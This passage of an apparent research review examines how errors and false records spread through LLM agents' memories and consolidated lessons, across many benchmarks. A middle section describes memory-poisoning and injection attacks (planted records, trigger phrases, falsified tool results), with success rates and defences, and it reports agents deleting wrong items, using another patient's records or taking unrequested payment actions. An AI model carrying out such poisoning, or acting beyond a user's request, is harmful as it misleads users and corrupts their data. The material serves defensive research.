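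The controlled experiments also don't show whether a false result makes an agent more likely to make new errors. An agent that applies a false exchange rate to ten invoices produces ten wrong totals, but it may have done every calculation correctly. Correcting the rate would then fix all ten, though later tasks could still go wrong if the agent had saved the false rate to memory.

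## Experiments with stored runs and facts, including planted ones

Xiong and colleagues studied what happens when agents save their work for use in later tasks. They ran three agents through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks each and varied the rule for what went into memory.

The first agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records. The second predicts the path a car should take over the next three seconds, and the third reads network traffic data and identifies the type of attack, if there is one. Before each task, the agent retrieved the most similar past runs and read them as demonstrations, with four runs for the first agent, one for the second and three for the third. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini.

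Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored runs and followed one of four rules for adding new ones: add none, add all, add only those a language model approved, or add only those that matched the known correct answer. The last rule stood in for careful checking by a person. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network security |
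|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs approved by a model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On the hospital and driving tasks, saving everything was worse than saving nothing. The ground-truth filter did best on all three sets of tasks, but a deployed agent rarely has the correct answers to check against. On the network tasks, the other three rules differed by less than a point, which could easily be due to chance.

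The model filter more than doubled the hospital agent's accuracy compared with no filter, which is surprising given how poor the filter was. It stored a run whenever the model classified the task as finished. Judging by the final size of the memory, it accepted about three quarters of the runs. Since the agent got only 31.4% of tasks right, more than half of the runs added must have been wrong. The improvement fits the earlier feedback model, in which even a mediocre filter prevents many later errors. On the driving tasks, however, the agent with a model filter did worse than the one with a fixed memory, so the extra examples didn't make up for the errors among them.

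### Experience-following

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to a tendency they call experience-following. The more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. For the hospital agent, they measured the similarity between outputs with software that detects copied code. As the memory grew, the agents found closer matches for each task, and their outputs became more like the stored ones.

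This correlation doesn't prove imitation, because similar tasks tend to have similar correct solutions. Stronger evidence is that close matches helped only when the memory was clean. The driving agent found close matches with both the ground-truth filter and the looser rules, but its success rate was high with the filter and much lower with the looser rules.

The best evidence is the comparison in which the driving agent retrieved the same past runs with the errors in their paths corrected. It immediately did better under every rule for adding runs, and the gap widened over time if the agent had stored everything or used the model filter. In a separate test, random noise in the starting records quickly lowered performance, even though the agent added nothing to its memory.

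With the ground-truth filter, the gap narrowed instead, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own records than with the corrected ones. Perhaps the model can adapt a path it produced itself more easily than the ideal one.

Xiong and colleagues repeated part of the driving experiment with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and saw the same trends. But these runs compared only a fixed memory with versions of the ground-truth filter, so the evidence that storing everything does harm comes only from GPT-4o-mini. None of these models is current, and the size of the effect could be quite different in the models of late 2026.

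### Deleting old runs

A stored run can be correct and still be a poor guide for the tasks where the agent retrieves it. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay, and tested two rules for removing such runs. The first deletes runs that the agent has hardly used, which for the hospital agent meant any run it had not retrieved in the last 200 tasks. The second deletes runs that led to poor results on average, once the agent has retrieved them at least five times or so.

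| Filter and deletion rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth filter, no deletion | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Ground-truth filter, little-used runs deleted | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Ground-truth filter, runs with poor results deleted | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Ground-truth filter, both rules | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |
| Model filter, no deletion | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
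| Model filter, runs with poor results deleted | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |

With the ground-truth filter, deleting little-used runs shrank the memory by 60–83% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Deleting runs that led to poor results raised accuracy by up to 4.4 points. The filter had already kept out the wrong runs, so this gain came from removing correct ones, which supports Qiu and colleagues' point that a correct example can hurt performance.

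The same rule lowered the network agent's score by 7.6 points when a language model judged the results. If a judge rates good runs as bad, useful runs are deleted along with harmful ones. An unreliable judge may therefore be safer for deciding what to add than what to delete.

Xiong and colleagues also show that new outputs resembled the deleted runs less than they resembled the remaining ones. This is weaker evidence for misaligned replay than it appears, because the deletion rule selects runs that preceded failures, and a failed attempt will usually differ from a correct stored run whatever caused the failure.

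### Facts about a user

Chat assistants often store facts about the user instead of whole runs. The memory system extracts facts from each conversation, updates old ones, and retrieves the relevant ones when the user asks something. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests these steps separately. Its simulated conversations with 20 invented users contain almost 15,000 facts to remember. They also contain planted false statements about the user, which the system should not store. The assistant makes these statements, and the user neither confirms nor corrects them.

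| Memory system | True facts stored | False facts stored | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% | 25.5% | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% | 16.4% | 54.1% | 22.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 35.3% | 30.0% |
| Zep | Not measured | Not measured | 47.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% |

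Mem0, Supermemory and Memobase stored false statements at least as often as true ones. MemOS did better, but still stored more than half of the false ones. When Chen, Niu and colleagues padded the conversations with irrelevant material to about a million tokens per user, MemOS stored 71% of the false statements. An assistant's own mistake can easily be stored permanently as a fact about the user if the user doesn't correct it.

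Nearly all the failed updates were omissions, and at most about 1% of updates introduced something wrong. Often the system had nothing to update because it had never stored the old fact, so a missed update doesn't always leave a false fact in memory.

Chen, Niu and colleagues attribute most of the wrong answers to extraction, because systems that extracted more facts also answered more questions correctly. That is plausible, but the systems differ in many other ways. A comparison with error-free memory, like Xiong and colleagues', would show how many answers improve when the stored facts are correct.

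Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, tested what happens when two stored facts conflict. They simulated 12 users with about 52 conversations each and asked questions about three kinds of conflict. In the first, a fact had truly changed, such as the user's job. In the second, a later remark falsely contradicted something that can't change. In the third, two preferences were both true but under different conditions.

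Six memory systems averaged 36% accuracy after a true change, 29% after a false contradiction and 59% for conditional preferences. LangMem did best after true changes, at 50%, but got only 19% right after false contradictions. A system that always trusts the newest statement would have the same weakness. But some of these errors may be reasonable guesses, because users also contradict themselves when they correct an earlier mistake. Even the best system was right only 25% of the time when asked whether the history contained incompatible statements.

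To find the source of the errors, Tao and colleagues checked whether the fact supporting the right answer was among the top three the system retrieved. In most systems, that fact was usually missing when the answer was wrong. LangMem was an exception after true changes. It retrieved the right fact 78% of the time but gave the right answer only 50% of the time, so the answering model often got the question wrong even when LangMem had retrieved the right fact.

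When a system fails to retrieve a fact, the search may have failed, or the system may never have stored the fact or may have overwritten it. On conditional preferences, Memobase found the right fact no more often when it retrieved five items instead of two, which suggests that its memory no longer held many of these preferences in usable form. The results of the two benchmarks are therefore compatible, although one attributes most failures to extraction and the other to retrieval. Errors that a model adds when it rewrites its memories are a separate problem.

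MemOS had the best overall score in both studies. Zhiyu Li, a co-author of both, works at the company MemTensor and is the first author of the paper that introduced MemOS, so the rankings need independent confirmation. There is less reason to doubt that all the systems tested, including MemOS, performed poorly.

### What planted records can show

Security researchers deliberately put false records into agents' memories. Because they know which record is false, they can check whether the agent follows it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes an attack that resembles an ordinary accident. The attacker alters one tool result but not the user's requests or the memory software. The agent itself then saves the false result at the end of the session and may retrieve it in later ones.

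An attack's success rate is not an estimate of how often accidental errors do harm. For one false record, the chance of harm on a given task is roughly

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved) × P(followed)

An attacker makes sure that a planted record gets stored and designs it so that the agent retrieves it for the right tasks. Suppose an agent follows 60% of the false records it retrieves. If it retrieves a planted record on 80% of the targeted tasks, the attack succeeds on 48% of them. If it retrieves an accidental error of the same kind on 5% of its tasks, the error does harm on 3% of them. The share of retrieved false records that the agent follows is the most informative factor for studying error propagation. However, an agent can produce far more false records than an attacker could plant unnoticed. When Xiong and colleagues' hospital agent stored everything, about 87% of its new records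 were wrong.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker the most power. The attacker could write directly to the memory, and the user's request had to contain a special trigger phrase. Between 2 and 20 planted records were enough to attack three agents, which handled driving, general questions and hospital records. On average, all the retrieved records were planted in 81.2% of tests. When the agents retrieved planted records, they took the attacker's chosen action 59.4% of the time. The paper's summary gives a success rate of over 80%, which matches only the retrieval figure.

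The paper also reports that 62.6% of tests ended in actual harm, such as a collision. The agents' ordinary mistakes probably caused some of that harm. In one set-up with Llama 3, the hospital agent took the planted action in only 7.7% of cases after retrieval, yet harm was recorded in 68.9%. The same agent got only a third of its tasks right without an attack.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by an ordinary user of an agent that kept one memory for all users. Through normal requests, the attacker got the agent to store false reasoning in 98.2% of attempts. When the victim later made requests, the agent produced the attacker's intended reasoning 76.8% of the time, for example by using another patient's records. Performance on unrelated shopping and hospital tasks barely changed, so a routine check of overall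 accuracy would probably not have revealed the attack.

These memories were nearly empty at the start, and the attacker sent about a quarter of all the requests. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of honest requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records but hardly changed in the online shop. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) retested the attack on a memory that already held six correct records about the victim. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 6% of the time when the agent retrieved three records and 38% when it retrieved ten. Correct records about the same subject seem to offer some protection, which an agent lacks when it makes its first mistake on an unfamiliar kind of task.

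*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) assumes only that the agent will read and act on a document supplied by the attacker. The resulting memory held 110 records, 10 of which recommended unsafe shortcuts such as skipping data checks. Those 10 records accounted for 23 of the agent's 48 retrievals across 12 ordinary requests. The paper says the agent then adopted the shortcuts, but its experiment measured only retrieval.

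### Newer models and lasting effects

Current models still act on false stored facts. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in a simulated environment where the attacker controlled a tool result. The false content could survive in the conversation history, external memory or a stored skill (a reusable procedure). In one case, a user asked an agent to delete a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent used a false product number from an earlier task and deleted the wrong item.

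The table shows how often attacks with false facts succeeded. Each figure for a single model is based on 150 cases. An attack counts in the "same request" column only if it succeeded before the agent finished the request in which it encountered the false content.

| Model | Same request | Conversation history | External memory | Stored skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.7% | 51.3% | 14.0% | 63.3% |
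| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 94.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 2.7% | 62.7% | 49.3% | 66.7% |
| Average of seven models | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Planted instructions, which told the agent to do something the user hadn't asked for, succeeded in about 33% of later requests on average, compared with 56% for false facts. This difference matters for accidental errors because an agent's own mistakes are much more like false facts than hidden commands. An agent can act on a false fact without any bad intention, while doing what the user requested.

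The figures for memory and skills also include cases in which the agent never saved the false fact. The agent saved it 68.0% of the time, and in those cases the attack succeeded 73.2% of the time. *MemPoison* (2026) reports a similar weakness in ten models. They got 91–97% of tasks right with a clean memory, but poisoned memories moved 55–67% of responses towards the attacker's goal. False records did more damage when they came from tools or other agents than from a user.

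How long the harm lasts depends on where the agent keeps the false fact. Li and colleagues placed up to 20 requests between planting a false fact and its use. The attack success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the fact was in the conversation history, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% when it was in a skill. They also gave failed attacks a second chance in a new session. With Qwen3.5-Plus, the share of saved false facts that had caused harm rose from 60.7% to 94.3%. This share is cumulative, so it could only go up, and some second attempts would succeed by luck, but the result shows that starting a new session doesn't remove the danger. Srivastava and He likewise argue that planted records keep working until somebody deletes them, though they infer this from the memory being saved to disk and did not follow the agent over time.

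The simulation may not reflect how real tools behave, so Li and colleagues also tested OpenCode, a working coding agent, with real files, databases and web requests in isolated workspaces. Attacks using false facts succeeded in 60% of cases with Qwen3.5-Plus and 74% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Defences against planted records

Li and colleagues tested three defences on four models. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 31.8% of the time on average. A warning in the agent's instructions lowered this to 21.4%, and a second model that flagged unsafe tool results lowered it to 19.8%. A monitor that could also block unsafe additions to memory lowered it the most, to 16.4%.

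Earlier defences did worse or worked only in narrow settings. Chen, Xiang and colleagues tried rewording the user's request and filtering out requests with unnatural text, but their attack still caused harm in 47–62% of tests. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o look for malicious requests. With a prompt written for the hospital attacks, it caught 261 of 270 of them, but no attacks on the shopping or question-answering agents. With a general prompt, it caught some of the attacks on every agent, but on one set of hospital records it also flagged 34 of 50 honest requests.

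Planted records let few additional harmful requests past the safety filter in *Membrane* (2026), which remembers past cases and uses them to decide which requests to refuse. With poison injected at a rate of 20%, the success rate of harmful requests rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, although wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. The filter treats retrieved cases only as suggestions, which may explain part of its resistance. It also retrieved the poisoned cases no more than 7.5% of the time, so they could rarely mislead it.

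Srivastava and He propose that the agent digitally sign every record it has produced and checked, and ignore unsigned records, but they do not test this. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) objects that a signature proves who wrote a record, not that the record is true, and that filters for unusual records miss forgeries that look ordinary. Both objections apply even more to honest mistakes. The billing agent would sign its own note about the rounding fix, and the note would look like any other.

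## Experiments in which agents turn experience into lessons

A memory can mislead an agent even if every run it is based on went well and nobody has tampered with it. Consolidating runs into short lessons saves space in the context and may make them useful for more tasks, but the model writing the lessons can misjudge which details of a run mattered.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, describe an agent in ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks, that had to examine a pencil under a desk lamp. By its fourth turn the lamp was on and the pencil lay beside it on the desk, but the game continued. The agent succeeded four turns later, when it picked up the pencil. ExpeL, a memory system that keeps a list of rules and revises it after successful runs, used this run and others to write a rule that a lamp task is complete once the lamp is on and the object is next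 to it, "either on the surface or in your hand".

The rule no longer included the condition that the agent must hold the object. The agent later failed a task that required looking at a vase, because it turned on the lamp next to the vase and declared the task finished. It had solved the same task without memory.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid because the only feedback on a run is often whether it succeeded, so a model that writes a lesson from the run has to guess which of the agent's actions were necessary. The full record of the pencil task contained the evidence against the rule, but the agent with the vase saw only the rule.

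### Worse results from correct solutions

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether consolidation does harm when the underlying experience is sound. They used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one into the other. Each puzzle combines a way of selecting objects, such as picking the largest one or everything inside a frame, with a change to them, such as a new colour.

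GPT-5.4 first solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. The researchers then showed it the same puzzles one at a time, each with a correct solution, and had it update its lessons after each one. After ten passes through the set, it solved only 10 of the 19 with the lessons in its context. Zhang and colleagues put its accuracy at about 54%. (Their abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, which contradicts their own results.)

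In one run of this kind, the memory shrank to a single lesson, a recipe for treating the largest object as a frame, erasing the frame and everything outside it, and hollowing out whatever was inside. GPT-5.4 then got a new puzzle that only required erasing all objects of one colour. It got all ten test grids right without memory, but none with the lesson, because it then wrote a program that looked for a frame.

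However, the drop from 100% to 54% overstates the harm. Zhang and colleagues chose the 19 puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, so some of the later failures may be due to chance. Accuracy averaged 55.8% over ten repeats of the experiment, but they don't report retesting GPT-5.4 on these puzzles without memory. They do report such a retest for a larger set of 33 puzzles, which GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory.

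| Memory | Average accuracy over ten runs | Puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one pass | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The loss on this set is still large, at 20 points. Even the 58.5% may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same ten runs to choose the puzzles.

The first pass hardly changed average accuracy, but the model could no longer solve 11 of the puzzles. It must therefore have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. So the early lessons made it more reliable on most puzzles and consistently wrong on the rest. After ten passes, its accuracy on the puzzles it could still solve had fallen to about 64%.

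### Merging and rewriting

The same solutions produced better lessons when GPT-5.4 consolidated them all at once. Over ten repetitions on the 19 puzzles, accuracy averaged 70.0% with lessons written in a single pass and 55.8% with lessons updated after every puzzle. The gap is much larger than the variation between runs. Since the solutions were identical, the difference must come from how the model processed them. On ALFWorld, step-by-step updating lowered scores by 17 to 38 points compared with a single pass.

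To find the harmful part of the process, Zhang and colleagues changed what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. They gave it 400 puzzles with solutions, one at a time, and then tested it on 50 new puzzles.

| Contents of the memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Lessons that the model could rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons that it could only add to | 50.0% |
| Lessons that it could add or delete but not rewrite | 64.0% |
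| Lessons written without seeing earlier lessons | 70.0% |
| Original solutions in words | 70.4% |
| Original solutions as code | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Forbidding rewriting while still allowing deletion raised accuracy by 20.8 points, and hiding earlier lessons when the model could only add to its memory raised it by 20.0. The 0.8-point difference is smaller than the two points each test puzzle is worth, and the researchers report no spread for these variants. Hiding earlier lessons didn't help when the model received eight puzzles per update.

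The table suggests that lessons aren't harmful in themselves. Lessons written independently of each other did about as well as the original solutions in words. Performance fell when the model used its old lessons to write new ones, which meant an early mistake could affect everything after it. A longer context can't explain the poor results, because the original solutions took up far more space than the lessons.

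Comparisons on other tasks also favour keeping runs separate, though less consistently. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 51.6% of ALFWorld tasks without memory, 57.1–75.3% across three lesson-writing systems, and 91.1% with the stored runs. A model had summarised each stored run, so the comparison tests the merging of runs more than the writing of summaries. But on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with lessons from one system (74%) than with any selection of stored runs (70% at best).

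Zhang and colleagues recommend letting agents decide when to consolidate. They report in their abstract that agents free to keep whole solutions were twice as accurate as agents forced to write lessons, but their ten-run results show no such advantage for choice alone. After 400 puzzles, agents that could choose scored higher than agents that could not when both updated after every puzzle (49.0% against 43.2%), but lower when both updated after every eight (39.8% against 47.8%). In another test, removing the stored solutions but keeping the lessons returned accuracy to the level without memory. The benefit seems to come from having the solutions available, regardless of who decides when to write lessons.

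### How lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three problems with the lessons themselves. The first is that the model groups runs that don't belong together. It often merged different kinds of puzzle into one lesson when it had to write lessons at every update. When it was free to keep whole solutions, it eventually collected examples of all six kinds, but this took 71 updates of eight puzzles each.

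Another problem is that lessons can lose their conditions, as in the lamp rule. On ALFWorld, lessons about putting an object somewhere misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first. The researchers also ran agents through 15 kinds of task in ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments. An agent with one memory for everything finished 203 points behind an agent that wrote a separate memory for each kind of task. A language model judged the lessons and found about five times as many overgeneral ones and about twenty times as many useless ones in the shared memory as in the separate memories.

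Lessons can also be too narrow. After repeated practice on one kind of puzzle, the model still solved the puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations of them.

Failed attempts lead the model to write invented rules into its lessons. In one case, several failed programs contained a line that erased the leftmost cell of a row. The model took this for a deliberate step and wrote a detailed lesson about straightening letter-like shapes by shifting their strokes, although no puzzle in the set had such a rule. This is a simple form of error propagation, in which a bug in one attempt becomes an instruction for later ones.

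Most of this evidence comes from case studies and a language model's judgments, which can't show how much harm a particular lesson did. In one direct test, Zhang and colleagues removed one lesson from an agent's memory for WebShop, the simulated online shop, and the agent's success rate rose. The lesson had encouraged the agent to keep clicking through pages of products instead of buying one.

Some of the harm also depends on how much the model relies on its lessons. The researchers searched automatically for a better prompt for a model with a badly degraded memory, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt they found instructed the model to work out the rule from the examples first and treat the stored strategy as a tentative hint. As often happens with false tool results, the model had better evidence in its context but gave it too little weight.

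### Agents that manage their own memory

A more capable model might consolidate better, especially if it can reread and correct its notes. Zhang and colleagues gave four recent models full control of their memory files in OpenCode, a coding agent, with reasoning set to the maximum. They tested each model on 50 puzzles at several points during a stream of 400.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps | Change from no memory |
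|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% | −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% | +8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% | −10 |

All four models improved and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished 8 points above its no-memory level, although the table's original caption says that every model fell to that level or below.

The declines from the best score are also partly a statistical effect. The best of several noisy scores is likely to be lucky, so a later score will usually be lower even if the memory hasn't changed. GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle better than its score without memory. The researchers' comparison of seven published memory systems has the same problem because it also measures the drop from the best score.

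Comparing the final score with the score without memory avoids this bias. The four models scored an average of 3 points lower with memory, a difference too small to show harm in a test of this size. But 400 steps of experience produced no average gain, and good early results evidently don't guarantee that a memory will stay useful.

### Errors that return after deletion

Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its effects. Suppose the billing agent follows its false lesson about rounding when it fixes refunds, and the system stores that run too. A model then reads the refund run and writes a new lesson that the same change works for all money calculations. If someone later deletes the original lesson, the refund run and the new lesson remain. Even if they delete both lessons, the agent could derive the error again from the run.

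Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this cycle error reproduction. They break the chance that it happens in a single round of lesson-writing into three parts:

P(bad lesson returns) = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the model reads at least one run influenced by a bad lesson, α is the chance that it then writes another bad lesson, and η is the chance that the system saves it. If q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.8, a bad lesson returns in 16% of rounds. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it is not evidence that the cycle occurs, but it helps show where to intervene. A system could lower q by excluding the affected runs, α by writing lessons more carefully, or η by checking lessons before saving them.

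Wang and colleagues' own solution is to save no lessons at all. Their design, which they call anti-persistence, stores only past runs and their outcomes. For each new task it works as follows:

1. The agent looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and compares how well different kinds of guidance worked on them.
2. It chooses one of four options: the past runs as they are, patterns of action from successful runs, a general strategy from successful runs, or warnings drawn from failed runs.
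3. It retrieves the relevant runs, usually up to five, and a model writes the guidance if the chosen option requires it.
4. The agent carries out the task with this guidance.
5. The system saves the run and its outcome and discards the guidance.

To choose an option in the second step, the agent gives each one a score:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar tasks the agent looked up, and n is how many of those used this option. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if the agent had to write guidance. The second term favours options that the agent has rarely tried, so that it doesn't settle too early on one that happened to work.

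Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an error can still return through the stored runs. But mistaken guidance can directly mislead the agent on only one task, and the agent starts again from the records for the next task.

### Results of discarding guidance

Wang and colleagues tested the design with three open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and the researchers then measured its success on tasks it had not seen. The table compares no memory with four kinds of memory.

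| Model and benchmark | None | Stored runs | Stored lessons | Both | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
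| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |

Temporary guidance averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for stored runs and 49.0% for stored lessons. It came first in seven of the nine settings. Both exceptions used Gemma. On ScienceWorld, combining runs and lessons scored 56.3%, against 54.1% for temporary guidance. On ALFWorld, Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes comments on its own failures, scored 98.0% against 97.3%.

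Stored lessons still outperformed no memory in all nine settings, so lessons can help even when they are less useful than the runs they came from. But the outcome depends on the system. ExpeL, which produced the lamp rule, lowered Llama 4 Scout's success rate on ALFWorld from 29.3% to 7.2%.

In a more direct comparison, the agent wrote guidance for each task as before, but saved it for later tasks instead of discarding it. Success rates fell in all four settings tested, from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld and by 3.3 to 12.3 points in the others. Saving the guidance clearly did harm, but this doesn't show that errors in old guidance were repeated in new lessons, because old guidance could have misled the agent just by not fitting the new task.

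The size of anti-persistence's lead is less certain, because the results depend heavily on its settings. When choosing an option, the agent gives slightly less weight to older outcomes. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on ALFWorld, success fell from 96.0% to 88.7% when the researchers removed this discount, and to 87.3% when they made it somewhat larger. The standard value did best in every such test, so some of the lead may reflect a fortunate choice of settings.

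### Is there evidence of error reproduction?

The evidence for the cycle itself is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. They then traced which earlier lessons had been in the agent's context during the runs that produced each new lesson. In most of six settings, new lessons were flagged more often when at least one of these earlier lessons had been flagged. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld.

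Task difficulty could again explain the pattern. If an agent often fails at tasks that involve heating food, its old and new lessons about heating will be flagged even if they are correct, because it retrieves them mostly for those tasks. Wang and colleagues don't claim a causal effect, and they lack the group sizes needed to judge how reliable the differences are.

They also gave Qwen3-Coder-Next sets of correct or deliberately wrong lessons for 30 AppWorld tasks. It succeeded on 40% of tasks with correct lessons, 23% with none and 20% with wrong ones. It completed only one fewer task with wrong lessons than with none, so the test shows that correct lessons help but gives little evidence that wrong ones do harm. The experiment ended before the agent could write new lessons from these runs.

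A better test would be to plant a false lesson, let the agent work with it for a while, and then delete it. The researchers could compare the lessons the agent writes afterwards with those of an agent that did the same tasks without the false lesson. If the error appeared more often in the first agent's lessons, it must have persisted through that agent's stored runs.

### Gain, regression and reruns

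An average score can hide harm, because a memory may help with some tasks and hurt with others. Lee and colleagues therefore report two rates. They first run the agent three times on each task without memory and count the task as solved if it succeeds at least twice. Then

gain = share of attempts with memory that succeed, on tasks not solved without it

regression = share of attempts with memory that fail, on tasks solved without it

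In one experiment, researchers tested an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash on five benchmarks, including ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, AppWorld and a simulated customer service desk. With ExpeL's rules, the agent solved about 62 tasks per trial that it normally failed, but failed about 64 that it normally solved. Its average score rose only from 79.5% to 80.3%.

Not all of those 64 failures were caused by the memory. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the attempts at tasks it had previously solved. A memory that had no effect would therefore be expected to show a regression rate of about 10%. Comparing one run without memory to one run with it, and attributing every new failure to the memory, will make any system look harmful. The three existing memory systems they tested had regression rates close to the rerun rate or higher.

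Lessons written separately for each run had a regression rate of 6.5%, lower than the rerun rate. This comparison shows only the net effect, so the lessons may still have caused some failures. For example, of 1,000 attempts at tasks that the agent normally solves, about 97 would fail without memory. If the lessons prevented 60 of these failures and caused 28 new ones, 65 attempts would fail, which matches the observed rate.

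Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol look for failures that memory had caused among 355 cases in which the agent failed with memory but succeeded in all three runs without it. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they diverged, and looked for a lesson that could explain the difference.

| Cause according to the judge | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 | The agent leaves the vase on the desk because of the lamp rule |
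| The lesson was correct but didn't apply | 41 | A man texts to request an order and a payment request, and the agent also texts him a confirmation because of a lesson about answering texts |
| The agent misread a correct lesson | 45 | A lesson says that the items in an order can be changed only once, and the agent infers that the address can be changed repeatedly |
| The agent overlooked a better lesson | 28 | The agent reads one page of contacts, despite a lesson about reading every page, and misses a friend |
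| No lesson explained the failure | 171 | The agent adds money to a payment account without being asked |

The judge thus linked 52% of the failures to a lesson that the agent had followed. It could blame a lesson if the agent mentioned it in its reasoning, or if the agent's actions followed the lesson and differed from those in the successful run. The 52% does not measure how many failures memory caused, because an agent might mention a lesson but fail for another reason, or follow one without mentioning it. Removing the lesson and rerunning the task several times would be a stronger test. Still, the agent had solved these tasks three times out of three, and in many cases its reasoning refers to the lesson that misled it.

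### Lessons linked to their sources

WikiTrace, Lee and colleagues' own memory system, stores each lesson with the run it came from. After every run, a model writes up to three lessons and a summary of why the run succeeded or failed. The system never merges or rewrites them. On a new task, the agent sees all the lessons and can open the summary or the full run behind any of them. Its instructions are to do so when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails.

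WikiTrace raised the average score to 90.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same lessons without their sources. Regression fell from 6.5% to 4.5%, and gain rose by about 8 points. The judge attributed 13 failures to wrong or inapplicable lessons when the agent used WikiTrace, and 26 when it used the lessons alone.

In one example from PlanCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a method that another lesson recommended. The agent with WikiTrace opened the record of the successful run, saw that the method worked, and completed the task. The agent with only the lessons followed the one that ruled out the method, and failed.

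The instructions probably contributed to the improvement, although Lee and colleagues attribute all of it to the source runs. On three of the benchmarks, agents with WikiTrace did better than agents with the lessons alone even in runs where they never opened a source, and they reported relying on fewer lessons in those runs. Being told when to doubt a lesson may have made them more selective. Testing an agent with the same instructions but no sources would show how much of the benefit comes from the instructions alone.

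The lessons themselves contributed 7.5 of the 10.7 points gained over no memory. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that lessons written separately do well. But each memory came from at most 54 training runs and never changed after that, so the experiment doesn't show whether links to sources would prevent a decline over hundreds of updates.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

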